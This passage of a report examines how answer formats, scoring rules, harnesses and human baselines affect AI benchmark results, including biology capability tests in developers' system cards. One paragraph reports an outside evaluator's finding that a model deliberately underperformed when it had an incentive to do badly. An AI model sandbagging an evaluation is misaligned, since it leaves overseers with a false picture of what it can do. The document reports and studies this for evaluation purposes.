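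Some of the credit also comes from lucky guesses. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.4% on QuALITY with separate questions. If it had known 60.5% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, the longer list would have lowered its score by about 8 points. Its score fell by 24 points, so the lower chance of guessing correctly explains only about a third of the drop.

### Is it the options or the long list?

A pooled prompt is longer than a single question and asks for several answers at once. To find out whether this alone lowers scores, Eltahir and colleagues built an unrelated pool. It keeps the questions, the correct answers, the instructions and the length of the list, but replaces every wrong option with a correct answer from another group. These are average accuracies for five models on QuALITY and seven on MMMU-Pro:

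| Format | QuALITY | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 75.8% | 39.5% |
| Pooled | 59.6% | 27.7% |
| Unrelated pool | 84.2% | 79.8% |

All eleven text models did at least as well on QuALITY with the unrelated pool as with separate questions. They can evidently handle a list of 20 options, and they lose accuracy only when the list contains plausible wrong answers. The length of the list is therefore unlikely to explain losses of 15 or 20 points. It could still lower accuracy slightly, because unrelated options are so easy to dismiss that the resulting gain could hide a small loss.

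On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of the models' choices came from the question's own four options, compared with 20% for random picks. When Gemini 3.6 Flash chose from a question's own options, it was right 90.2% of the time, close to its multiple-choice score of 91.6%, so it lost points mainly by choosing options from other questions.

Length does matter when each question comes with its own passage. When the researchers grouped questions from five different QuALITY articles, putting all five articles in one prompt, average accuracy fell to 38.7%. On RACE, a reading test with shorter passages, mixing passages instead helped the models regain about a third of the accuracy they had lost, probably because options about another passage are less tempting.

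### Which models lost most

Pooling lowered every model's accuracy on every benchmark. On QuALITY, the elimination credit ranged from 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, to 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Pooling therefore widened the gap between the best and worst models from 25 to 46 points, which made the models easier to tell apart.

The rankings stayed similar on the four main text benchmarks, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. On the three image and video benchmarks, the correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. Only nine models were tested on these, and on one, a test of medical images, eight of the nine scored within about seven points of each other. When scores are that close, small differences in credit, or luck, can change many ranks, so the lower correlations don't necessarily mean that pooling affects these models more unevenly.

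Two pairs of models on other benchmarks provide better evidence of a reversal than gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 12B do on QuALITY.

| Benchmark | Model | Separate questions | Pooled | Elimination credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 |
| QuALITY | Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 26B | 72.5% | 51.8% | 20.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.1% | 59.7% | 9.4 |
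| MMMU-Pro | InternVL3-8B | 39.6% | 22.1% | 17.5 |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 26.9% | 6.4 |

For the pairs on MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro, the gap in each format is larger than the three points that Eltahir and colleagues treat as noise. Each gap is also more than three standard errors, assuming all answers are independent. InternVL3-8B fell from fourth place to last among the nine image models.

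Blind guessing can't explain these reversals. On QuALITY, a longer list should have lowered Gemma 3 12B's score slightly more than gpt-oss-120b's, because Gemma scored lower and so had more questions to guess on. The number of points a model loses also depends on the test. Gemma 4 26B lost 12 points on QuALITY and 21 on MMLU-Pro, while gpt-oss-120b lost 20 and 8. All these models answered with little or no reasoning, and they might lose fewer points if they could work out each answer first.

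### A new floor at zero

Lowering the chance floor removes the points that weak test-takers gain by luck, but it can leave them with no points. The table shows the pooled results on GPQA, where each model answered 83 groups of five science questions.

| Model | Questions right | Groups entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.2% | 29 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 56.6% | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50.8% | 6 |
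| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.7% | 5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 37.6% | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.9% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4% | 0 |

Five models completed no group, although their accuracy ranged from 23% to 45%. When ranked by completed groups, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite looks no better than Qwen2.5-7B, which got about half as many questions right. It also ranks below gpt-oss-20b, which was less accurate. If each question were answered right or wrong independently of the others, Flash-Lite would complete one or two groups on average and gpt-oss-20b about one. gpt-oss-20b may rank higher by luck, or because its right answers are concentrated in fewer groups, like model B's.

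Larger groups have the same effect. When Eltahir and colleagues raised the group size on QuALITY from three questions to six, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 70% to 64%, but its all-correct rate fell from 35% to 9%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 42% of questions correctly in groups of six but got no group entirely right.

The strictest version also deletes some correct answers from the list and requires the model to write "none" for those questions. With two of five answers missing on QuALITY, the best model got 30% of groups entirely right. Five of the eleven models got no groups entirely right, and two others got one in 300. The main reason is that seven of the eight open-weight models gave an answer to at least 87% of the questions whose answer was missing. Counting these mistakes separately helps distinguish models with the same accuracy. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were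 equally accurate, at about 75%, on the questions whose answers were still listed, but Flash-Lite answered 70% of the unanswerable ones and 3.6 Flash only 28%.

The loss of information is easy to calculate for true-or-false statements. Suppose a blind guesser and a model that judges 60% of statements correctly both take 100 questions with ten statements each. The model leads by 10 points, or about 4.5 standard errors, when each statement is scored separately. If a question counts only when all ten judgments are correct, the model gets 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6% of questions right, and both score zero about half the time.

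### The Virology Capabilities Test

AI developers use multiple-response questions to evaluate specialised knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, shows four to ten statements per question and gives credit only if every statement is judged correctly. Someone who guessed at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right 1 time in 16 and a ten-statement question right 1 time in 1,024.

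Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces the developer's model Beam, gives results for 13 open-weight models. The full test has 279 questions, and each model answered three times each of the 107 that need no images.

| Test-taker | Questions entirely right |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5% |
| Beam | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% |
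| Kimi K2.6 | 50.5% |
| Human experts | 21.1% |

With 107 questions, a score of 52% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the test can't reliably rank these six models. But the models' lead over the experts is much too large to be due to chance.

The experts could have scored 21% while judging most statements correctly. If every question had seven statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 80% of statements correctly would get 21% of questions fully right, and someone who judged 91% correctly would get 52%. A 31-point lead could therefore come from an 11-point difference in accuracy on individual statements. Reflection reports only exact matches, so the actual difference could be larger or smaller.

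Exact-match scores also depend on how a model replies. The standard instruction contains the placeholder "$LETTERS" for the selected options, and some models copied the dollar sign into their answers. The program treated these clear selections as missing until Reflection changed it to remove the sign. Refusals also count as wrong answers.

### Seven formats in art history

*EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested twelve models on 871 art history questions in seven formats. Of these, 668 were about Renaissance painting and came from an Italian schoolbook publisher's online exercises, and 203 came from American Advanced Placement exams. The last column gives the odds of a right answer relative to multiple choice, adjusted for the model, the language and whether the question included an image.

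| Format | Questions | How the score is calculated | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 370 | Right or wrong | 1 |
| Multiple response | 117 | F1 | 1.66 |
| True or false | 83 | Share of statements right | 0.94 |
| Placing words in a text | 108 | Share of words placed correctly | 0.73 |
| Filling gaps without a word list | 75 | Share of gaps filled correctly | 0.43 |
| Filling gaps from a word list | 69 | Share of gaps filled correctly | 0.26 |
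| Finding the wrong words in a text | 49 | F1 | 0.05 |

Multiple choice had a clear ceiling effect. The five best models scored between 94.3% and 96.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals, and all twelve models answered 37 of the questions correctly. The same five models' averages over the seven formats ranged from 64.8% to 82.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest multiple-choice score but only the third-highest average, 14 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had led on multiple choice by less than a point, so its drop to third shows differences that the ceiling had hidden rather than a clear reversal.

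Finding errors was by far the hardest format. Its odds ratio of about 0.05 turns a 90% chance of success into one of about 29%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice but only 6.2% on finding errors, where GPT-5.4 Nano scored 1.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.8%, so the task is possible. All-correct scoring can't explain the low scores, because the format was scored with F1, which gives partial credit.

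The comparison doesn't establish Spinaci and colleagues' conclusion that knowing art history and being able to use that knowledge are distinct capabilities, though they may be, because the questions are not matched. All the questions outside multiple choice are in Italian, so the effects of language and format can't be separated. The scoring rules also differ. Multiple response appears easier than multiple choice, which Spinaci and colleagues attribute to partial credit. Filling gaps from a word list appears harder than filling them from memory, although a list should help. The program accepted near matches for the open gaps but required exact ones for the gaps with a list, and the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

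Some models may also have had trouble with the form of the reply, since each had to return its answers in a strict data format. When the researchers also asked for a justification of two to four sentences, one model's score on fill-in-the-gap questions with a word list rose by 41 points and another's fell by 35. A short justification is unlikely to change a model's knowledge of Renaissance painting that much, so scores in these formats probably differ partly because some models are better at producing structured answers.

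### Harder formats and harder questions

Examiners often use open formats for their hardest questions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of format from that of difficulty. In the PISA 2018 mathematics test, for example, 3,122 Norwegian pupils' odds of a right answer were about a third as high on open questions as on multiple-choice ones, comparing pupils of the same ability and gender. A pupil with a 75% chance of answering a typical multiple-choice question correctly would have about a 50% chance on an open one.

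But the difficulty of the open questions varied three times as much, and the hardest ones had no multiple-choice counterpart, so no statistical adjustment can show how pupils would have done at that level with answer options. Format accounted for only 11.5% of the differences in difficulty. The estimate of its effect is also imprecise, and the true odds ratio could plausibly lie between about 0.16 and 0.69.

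*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, has the same problem. It has two sets of science questions. Answers in the Olympiad set are a number, a formula or a short phrase. Answers in the Research set are long, and a language model grades them with a ten-point rubric, on which seven points is a pass. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set.

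The 52-point gap looks like the price of a harder format, but almost everything else differs too:

| | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the published set | 100 | 60 |
| Writers | 42 former olympiad medallists and coaches | 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors |
| Intended difficulty | At least that of an international olympiad | At least three to five hours of a researcher's work |
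| Selection against OpenAI's own models | Writers changed questions that a model answered correctly | Writers dropped or rewrote questions on which a model scored highly |
| Grading | Comparison with a short answer | Ten-point rubric |

Neither set offers answer options, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of removing them. There is also no human baseline, which might have shown whether experts find the Research questions so much harder too. During selection, the writers removed questions that OpenAI's models could answer, so those models' scores are hard to compare with the scores of other developers' models.

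A comparison would need the same problems in both formats, which may be impossible for some problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) notes that questions with easily checked answers often leave less room for open-ended work. For example, a question that requires analyzing why a synthesis succeeds has no single short answer, and rewriting it to have one would make it a different question.

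The pass mark adds difficulty that testers could remove. It is a milder form of all-correct scoring, and models with very different abilities can have the same pass rate. Suppose a rubric has ten items worth a point each. A model that has a 54% chance of earning each point, independently of the others, averages 5.4 points and passes 25% of the time. A model that solves a quarter of the problems perfectly and earns nothing on the rest averages 2.5 points and also passes 25% of the time. Average points would distinguish these two models. Wang and colleagues note that testers could report average points or use another threshold.

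## Choosing a format for evaluations of AI capability

A format that separates two strong models may give two weak ones the same score of zero. Whether that matters depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

### Four purposes

An evaluator may want to rank models, track progress from one model to the next, show that a model has a capability, or show that it lacks one.

| Purpose | Floors and ceilings that endanger it | What helps |
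|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Any floor or ceiling near the scores of the models in question | A format that spreads those models' scores out |
| Tracking progress | A floor under the early models or a ceiling over the later ones | One format throughout, with room at both ends |
| Showing that a model has a capability | A high chance floor, especially if the options also contain clues | Open answers or all-correct scoring |
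| Showing that a model lacks a capability | A floor at zero that comes from the format, or a ceiling below the threshold | The easiest fair format and the strongest elicitation |

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to draw out what a model can do, including choosing the response format, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the time to reason.

A strict format can make steady progress appear to speed up. Suppose four successive models judge 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of statements correctly, and each question has seven statements. If mistakes are independent and a question counts only when all seven judgments are correct, the models score 3%, 8%, 21% and 48%.

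When a test's format changes, scores from before and after the change can't be plotted as one series. In its system card for GPT-5, the document reporting the model's safety tests, OpenAI notes that earlier cards used a single-answer version of a virology test. The test's developer had since replaced it with a harder multiple-response version. An evaluator who has to change formats can run a few models in both to show how much the change alone affects scores.

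A ceiling does little harm when a test is meant to show that a model has a capability. A model that scores 97% on a sound test has the capability, even if another model would score 99%. But a ceiling below the danger threshold can make a dangerous model look safe. If so many questions are unanswerable that even a perfect model would score 64%, as could happen with open answers on GPQA Diamond, no model can reach a threshold of 70%.

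### Low scores on hard tests

A score of 10% on a hard open-answer test doesn't by itself show that a model can't do the task. That conclusion also requires that the grader credited correct answers, the format required nothing beyond the capability being tested, the model tried, and the set-up let it do its best.

A score can be low merely because of the form of the reply. For example, models lost points on the Virology Capabilities Test because of stray dollar signs.

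Models also refuse to answer, particularly in tests of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) therefore gives two scores for a multiple-choice test of practical biology, one as graded and one that counts every refusal or evasive answer as a success. The model scored just above the experts' consensus of 80% when refusals counted as successes, and below it as graded. Its ability probably lies between the two scores, so this test can't rule out that it matches the experts.

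A model may deliberately underperform on a test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points when it had an incentive to do badly. Apollo saw no such drop when the model had no explicit goal that gave it a reason to underperform.

The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent 30 attempts at an exercise in a simulated computer network, and the agent succeeded once. In an earlier round, it had failed all 16 attempts. A model that succeeds one time in 30 has a 58% chance, (29/30)¹⁶, of failing 16 times in a row, so the earlier result was very weak evidence that the agent couldn't do the exercise.

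In its system cards, OpenAI describes the results of such tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Yet in the GPT-5.4 card, it also uses test results to rule out that the model is as capable as a good mid-career research engineer. A lower bound supports this conclusion only if better elicitation would not close the gap, which is more plausible when the gap is large. On one of the tests, which consisted of 20 problems that had each taken a team at OpenAI more than a day, the best model scored 8.33%.

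OpenAI didn't test GPT-5.5 Instant for this capability because the model is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several other tests. Using that ranking in place of a measurement is only safe if the two models rank in the same order across different kinds of tasks.

### Scores with options as an upper limit

To show that a model lacks a capability, evaluators would do better to use an easy format, such as multiple choice, because a model that does badly even with answer options will usually do no better without them.

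Let o be the model's open score. Let s be the share of those correctly answered questions that it gets wrong when it sees options, and g the share of the remaining questions that it gets right with options. Then

score with options = o × (1 − s) + (1 − o) × g

A model's score with options is at least as high as its open score, o, if (1 − o) × g is at least o × s. Here g is the share of its wrong open answers that become right when options are added, and s is the share of its right open answers that become wrong. Suppose a model guesses among four options whenever it can't answer without them, so that g is 25%. If its open score is 50%, s can be as high as 25%. If its open score is 90%, s can be no higher than 2.8%. The score with options is therefore least reliable as an upper limit on the open score near the ceiling, because there are few wrong answers left for options to correct. On the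 social bias questions in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, all five models scored higher without options.

The limit also fails for models that handle options badly. In Cocchieri and colleagues' medical tests, Llama 3 8B scored 70.6% on open questions and 65.6% with options. If it did at least as well as blind guessing on the questions it got wrong in open form, then with options it must have missed at least 17% of the questions it had got right without them, though generous grading may have raised its open score. Falcon-7B is a more extreme case. It scored at chance on school science questions when graded on the letter it chose, although it knew many of the answers.

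Before treating a low multiple-choice score as an upper limit on a model's ability, an evaluator should check that the model can handle the format by giving it very easy questions and reordering the options. If the model passes, a low multiple-choice score is much better evidence of inability than a low score on the same questions in open-ended form, with the rest of the elicitation unchanged.

### Biology tests in OpenAI's system cards

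OpenAI uses several formats to judge whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. These are the four biology tests in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026:

| Test | Format | Expert baseline | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Multiple response | 22.1% (median) | Above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short open answer | 54% (consensus) | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80% (consensus) | Just above with refusals as successes, below without |
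| TroubleshootingBench | Short open answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

FutureHouse created ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI made 108 of its questions open-ended because this made the test "harder and more realistic". Realism is a good reason if the purpose is to show that a model can help in a laboratory, since a scientist with a failed experiment has no list of possible explanations to choose from. Difficulty is a weaker reason, because a harder format also makes evaluators more likely to conclude wrongly that a model lacks the capability. OpenAI doesn't report multiple-choice scores on the same 108 questions, so readers of its system cards can't tell how much harder the test became or whether any models changed rank.

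In the table, the model beats the experts in the multiple-response test and loses to them in both open ones. The answer options may not be the cause, because the tests also contain different questions and OpenAI summarises the experts' scores differently in each. On ProtocolQA, the 19 scientists' median was 42% and their consensus 54%. On the tacit-knowledge test, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% and the consensus was 80%, so a model that scored 70% would beat most experts but not their consensus.

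GPT-5 scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA, as did every other model in the comparison. OpenAI didn't treat this low score as proof that the model was safe. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, tests models for developers before release. In April 2026, it gave a late version of GPT-5.5 three multiple-response tests and one open-answer test. The rubric for the open-answer test lists what an answer must contain and what it must not contain, so a model can lose marks for guessing many possibilities.

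| Test | Format | Score | Refused | Models ahead on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 52.0% | 0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 56.2% | 0% | Opus 4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 64.7% | 0.1% | Opus 4, GPT-5.4 |
| World Class Biology | Open answer | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 |

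GPT-5.5 came first on only one of the tests, but refusals complicate the comparison. On the open test, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest. If refusals counted as wrong, its score would fall to about 48%, below GPT-5.5's. Excluding refusals can also favour a model that refuses the harder questions. Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen test, so its first place there is based on less than a tenth of the questions. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered.

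A model can refuse a task and still give an answer. In SecureBio's tests of AI agents, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined the task and then gave a partly correct solution. For a safety evaluator, those solutions are evidence of capability.

SecureBio gives the virology score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is on these 322 questions, but not how well it would do on others. If the questions are a sample from a larger set of possible questions, the sampling adds a standard error of up to 2.8 points. OpenAI warns of the same problem with its own confidence intervals, which it calculates by resampling a model's attempts at a fixed set of questions.

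In an earlier set of SecureBio's results, which OpenAI published in the GPT-5 card, Grok 4 ranked first of five models on the molecular biology test, with 51.7%, and last on the open-answer test, with 37.4%. The other four scored between 44% and 48% on the open-answer test. The difference in format may not explain this reversal, because the two tests cover different material and Grok 4 may know less about the rarer topics in the open-answer test. That test also has only 96 questions, so the choice of questions could account for part of the gap.

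### Human baselines in the same format

A human baseline, the score of people on the same test, has to come from the same response format as the model's score, because answer options raise people's scores too. In a study by Mee and colleagues, medical students got 80% of questions right with options and 65% without. Suppose a model scores 72% on the same questions with options. An evaluator who compared this with the students' score without options would report that the model beats them by 7 percentage points, although it trails them by 8 when both have options.

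Subtracting 15 points from the model's score wouldn't fix the comparison, because that figure is an average for those students and questions. Answer options raise some models' scores by 30 points or more and lower others'. The people and the model should also be scored by the same rule and, as far as possible, have the same tools. OpenAI matched the test format when it had its 19 scientists take the open version of ProtocolQA instead of reusing a baseline from the multiple-choice version.

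Baselines can also be noisy. SecureBio's experts usually answer only some of the questions, chosen to fit their field. SecureBio places GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile of experts on World Class Biology, but one expert, who answered just two questions, did better. Someone with a 50% chance on each question would get both right a quarter of the time, so that expert's score is weak evidence of greater ability.

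The comparison with experts has now also reached a ceiling. GPT-5.5 scored above essentially every expert on all four tests, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the same result for OpenAI's next model. The models' percentile rank among experts has almost no room to rise, but their test scores can still improve. GPT-5.6 Sol improved most on the open-answer test, where it reached 68%.

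### Response format as part of elicitation

Other parts of the set-up can change scores even more than the response format does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for the same model in two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

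| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score rose from 62.7% with the Standard harness to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, while the cost fell from $26,000 to about $19,000. The Provider Adapter has a clear ceiling effect, so its results alone can't show whether reasoning effort makes a difference, whereas the Standard results range over 45 points. The claim in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model saturates the benchmark is true only with the Provider Adapter.

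ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions, so it is better for ranking. It uses the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, so that harness is better for finding out whether a model has the capability being tested. An evaluator who concluded from Astra's Standard score that it can't solve the remaining games would have been wrong.

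Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

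Comparing scores from different harnesses gives wrong results, just as comparing scores from different response formats does. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On that harness, the improvement was 55 points, which is still very large but well below the 92 points implied by the mismatched comparison.

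Comparisons with people need similar care. ARC Prize states that people can solve every game, while OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Both can be true because different people may solve different games, and the score also depends on how many moves a player needs. But a model that scored 60% would look better than people if compared with the average tester, and far worse if people are assumed to solve every game. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness where it could write and run code, and warns that its human testers had no such tools.

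### Choosing questions to suit each model

Adaptive testing reduces floor and ceiling effects by giving each model questions near its own level. On the item response curves described earlier, with a slope of 1, one well-matched open question provides as much information as five or six that are three units too easy or too hard.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this to language models. Their method works as follows:

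1. They fit a curve with a difficulty b and a slope a to each question, using the results of 102 models on six benchmarks.
2. A new model answers a first question, the same for every model, and the program estimates its ability θ.
3. The program picks the unused question with the most information at that estimate, a² × P(1 − P), where P is the model's estimated chance of success.
4. It updates the estimate and repeats the last step until it reaches a set number of questions or the standard error is small enough.

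They tested the method on six models at many points during their training. The table compares it with plain accuracy on random questions.

| Measure | 10 random | 10 adaptive | 500 random | 500 adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark | 20.0 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation from one point in training to the next | 29.0 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 4.9 |
| Rank correlation between amount of training and score | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

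Lower is better in the first two rows and higher in the last. Ten adaptive questions predicted ranks almost as well as 500 random ones. Part of the gain came from scoring with the curves, which cut the prediction error to 14.1 even when the ten questions were chosen at random. The method also avoided faulty questions, because wrong answer keys tend to produce flat curves. A random selection of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive selection.

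Adaptive testing can't raise a test's ceiling above the hardest questions in the pool. Hofmann and colleagues point out that if none of the 102 models solved a question, the method can't estimate its difficulty. A much stronger new model would soon reach these questions, and the program couldn't distinguish them by difficulty. Evaluators therefore have to refit the curves as models improve.

The curves also have no lower limit for guessing, even though five of the six benchmarks are multiple choice. A lucky guess on a hard question therefore counts as evidence of ability. The curves also describe questions in only one format. If a model can't answer by choosing a letter, easier multiple-choice questions won't measure its knowledge.

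### Comparing solutions after saturation

When every model solves a problem, they all get the same score, but they may differ in how they solved it. One model may fix a program right away, while another finds the same fix after ten failed commands. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences predict how well models do on harder problems.

The researchers simulated saturation with past models. For each half-year, they took the previous half-year's models as references and called a problem saturated if the three best references had all solved it. A language model then compared pairs of correct solutions to these problems and judged which showed more ability. The researchers used the references' known abilities to turn these judgments into a prediction for each new model, then checked that prediction against the model's results on the harder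 problems.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 on the ability scale. The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. Saturated scores give no information about a new model, so the baseline gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. Newer models are usually better, so a forecast that continued the trend would have been harder to beat.

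| Field | Baseline error | Error with paired solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |

In a test that also accounted for the uncertainty of each prediction, the improvement was significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Models use tools in these two fields, and their solutions record what they tried. Hiding the tool use raised the error in cybersecurity from 0.20 to 0.79 but made no difference in coding. A multiple-choice test that saves only the chosen letters would leave nothing to compare, which is another reason to keep full answers.

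The method failed on a new kind of model, the first reasoning models of early 2025. The squared error in mathematics was 6.20 for these models, against 0.24 for other models released at the same time. The judge underestimated all five reasoning models by two to three units. Paired solutions can help rank models after scores reach a ceiling, but they are poor evidence that a new model lacks a capability, because the method may underestimate new kinds of models.

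### A worked choice for three models

In a hypothetical example, a hospital laboratory wants an AI assistant to help technicians with faulty equipment, and an evaluator must rank three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Technicians will ask questions without listing possible answers, so the evaluator decides in advance to rank the models by their open-ended answers and use multiple-choice results as a check.

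The evaluator has 600 four-option questions, and reviewers find that 400 of them are clear without the options. Every model answers these 400 both with and without the options, using the same tools and time to reason. Before this, the evaluator confirms with twenty very easy questions in each format that all three models can reply in the required form.

| Model | With options | Open |
|---|---|---|
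| Alder | 91% | 62% |
| Birch | 89% | 72% |
| Cedar | 72% | 60% |

Because the models answer the same questions, the evaluator compares them question by question. If u questions are right only for one model and v only for the other, then with n questions

gap = (u − v)/n
standard error = √(u + v − (u − v)²/n) / n

In the open format, Birch alone answers 76 questions correctly, and Alder alone answers 36. Birch leads by 10 points, with a standard error of 2.6. The evaluator has three pairs to compare and has agreed beforehand to call an order undecided if the gap is less than 2.4 standard errors. This keeps the chance of at least one false verdict across the three pairs at about 5%. Birch's lead is 3.8 standard errors, so it seems safe.

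However, a language model graded the open answers. People who don't know which model wrote each answer regrade 100 from Alder and 100 from Birch. They find that the grader wrongly accepted two of Birch's answers and wrongly rejected one of Alder's. This reduces the estimated lead to 7 points and raises the standard error to 3.1, because 100 answers per model give only a rough estimate of the error rates. The lead is now 2.2 standard errors, so the evaluator has to call the order undecided.

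Regrading all 1,200 answers at a minute each takes 20 hours, which is reasonable for an important purchase. Suppose the regraded scores are 70% for Birch, 63% for Alder and 60% for Cedar.

| Pair | Gap with options (standard error) | Open gap after regrading (standard error) | Order on open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and Alder | Alder by 2 (1.7) | Birch by 7 (2.6) | Birch ahead |
| Birch and Cedar | Birch by 17 (2.5) | Birch by 10 (2.6) | Birch ahead |
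| Alder and Cedar | Alder by 19 (2.4) | Alder by 3 (2.6) | Undecided |

The evaluator reports the scores from both formats, the standard errors, the 200 excluded questions, the grading errors and any refusals. The evaluator should name Birch as the best of the three on open questions and leave second place undecided, but shouldn't claim that the format reversed the order of Alder and Birch, because Alder's lead on multiple-choice questions is small enough to be luck. If the laboratory also wants to know whether Birch matches its technicians, some technicians have to answer the open questions too.

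Rerunning the models on the same 400 questions wouldn't settle which model ranks second. If Alder's true lead over Cedar is 3 points, the test would need about 1,700 questions for the expected gap to reach even 2.4 standard errors. The evaluator can stop testing unless a difference that small would change what the laboratory buys.
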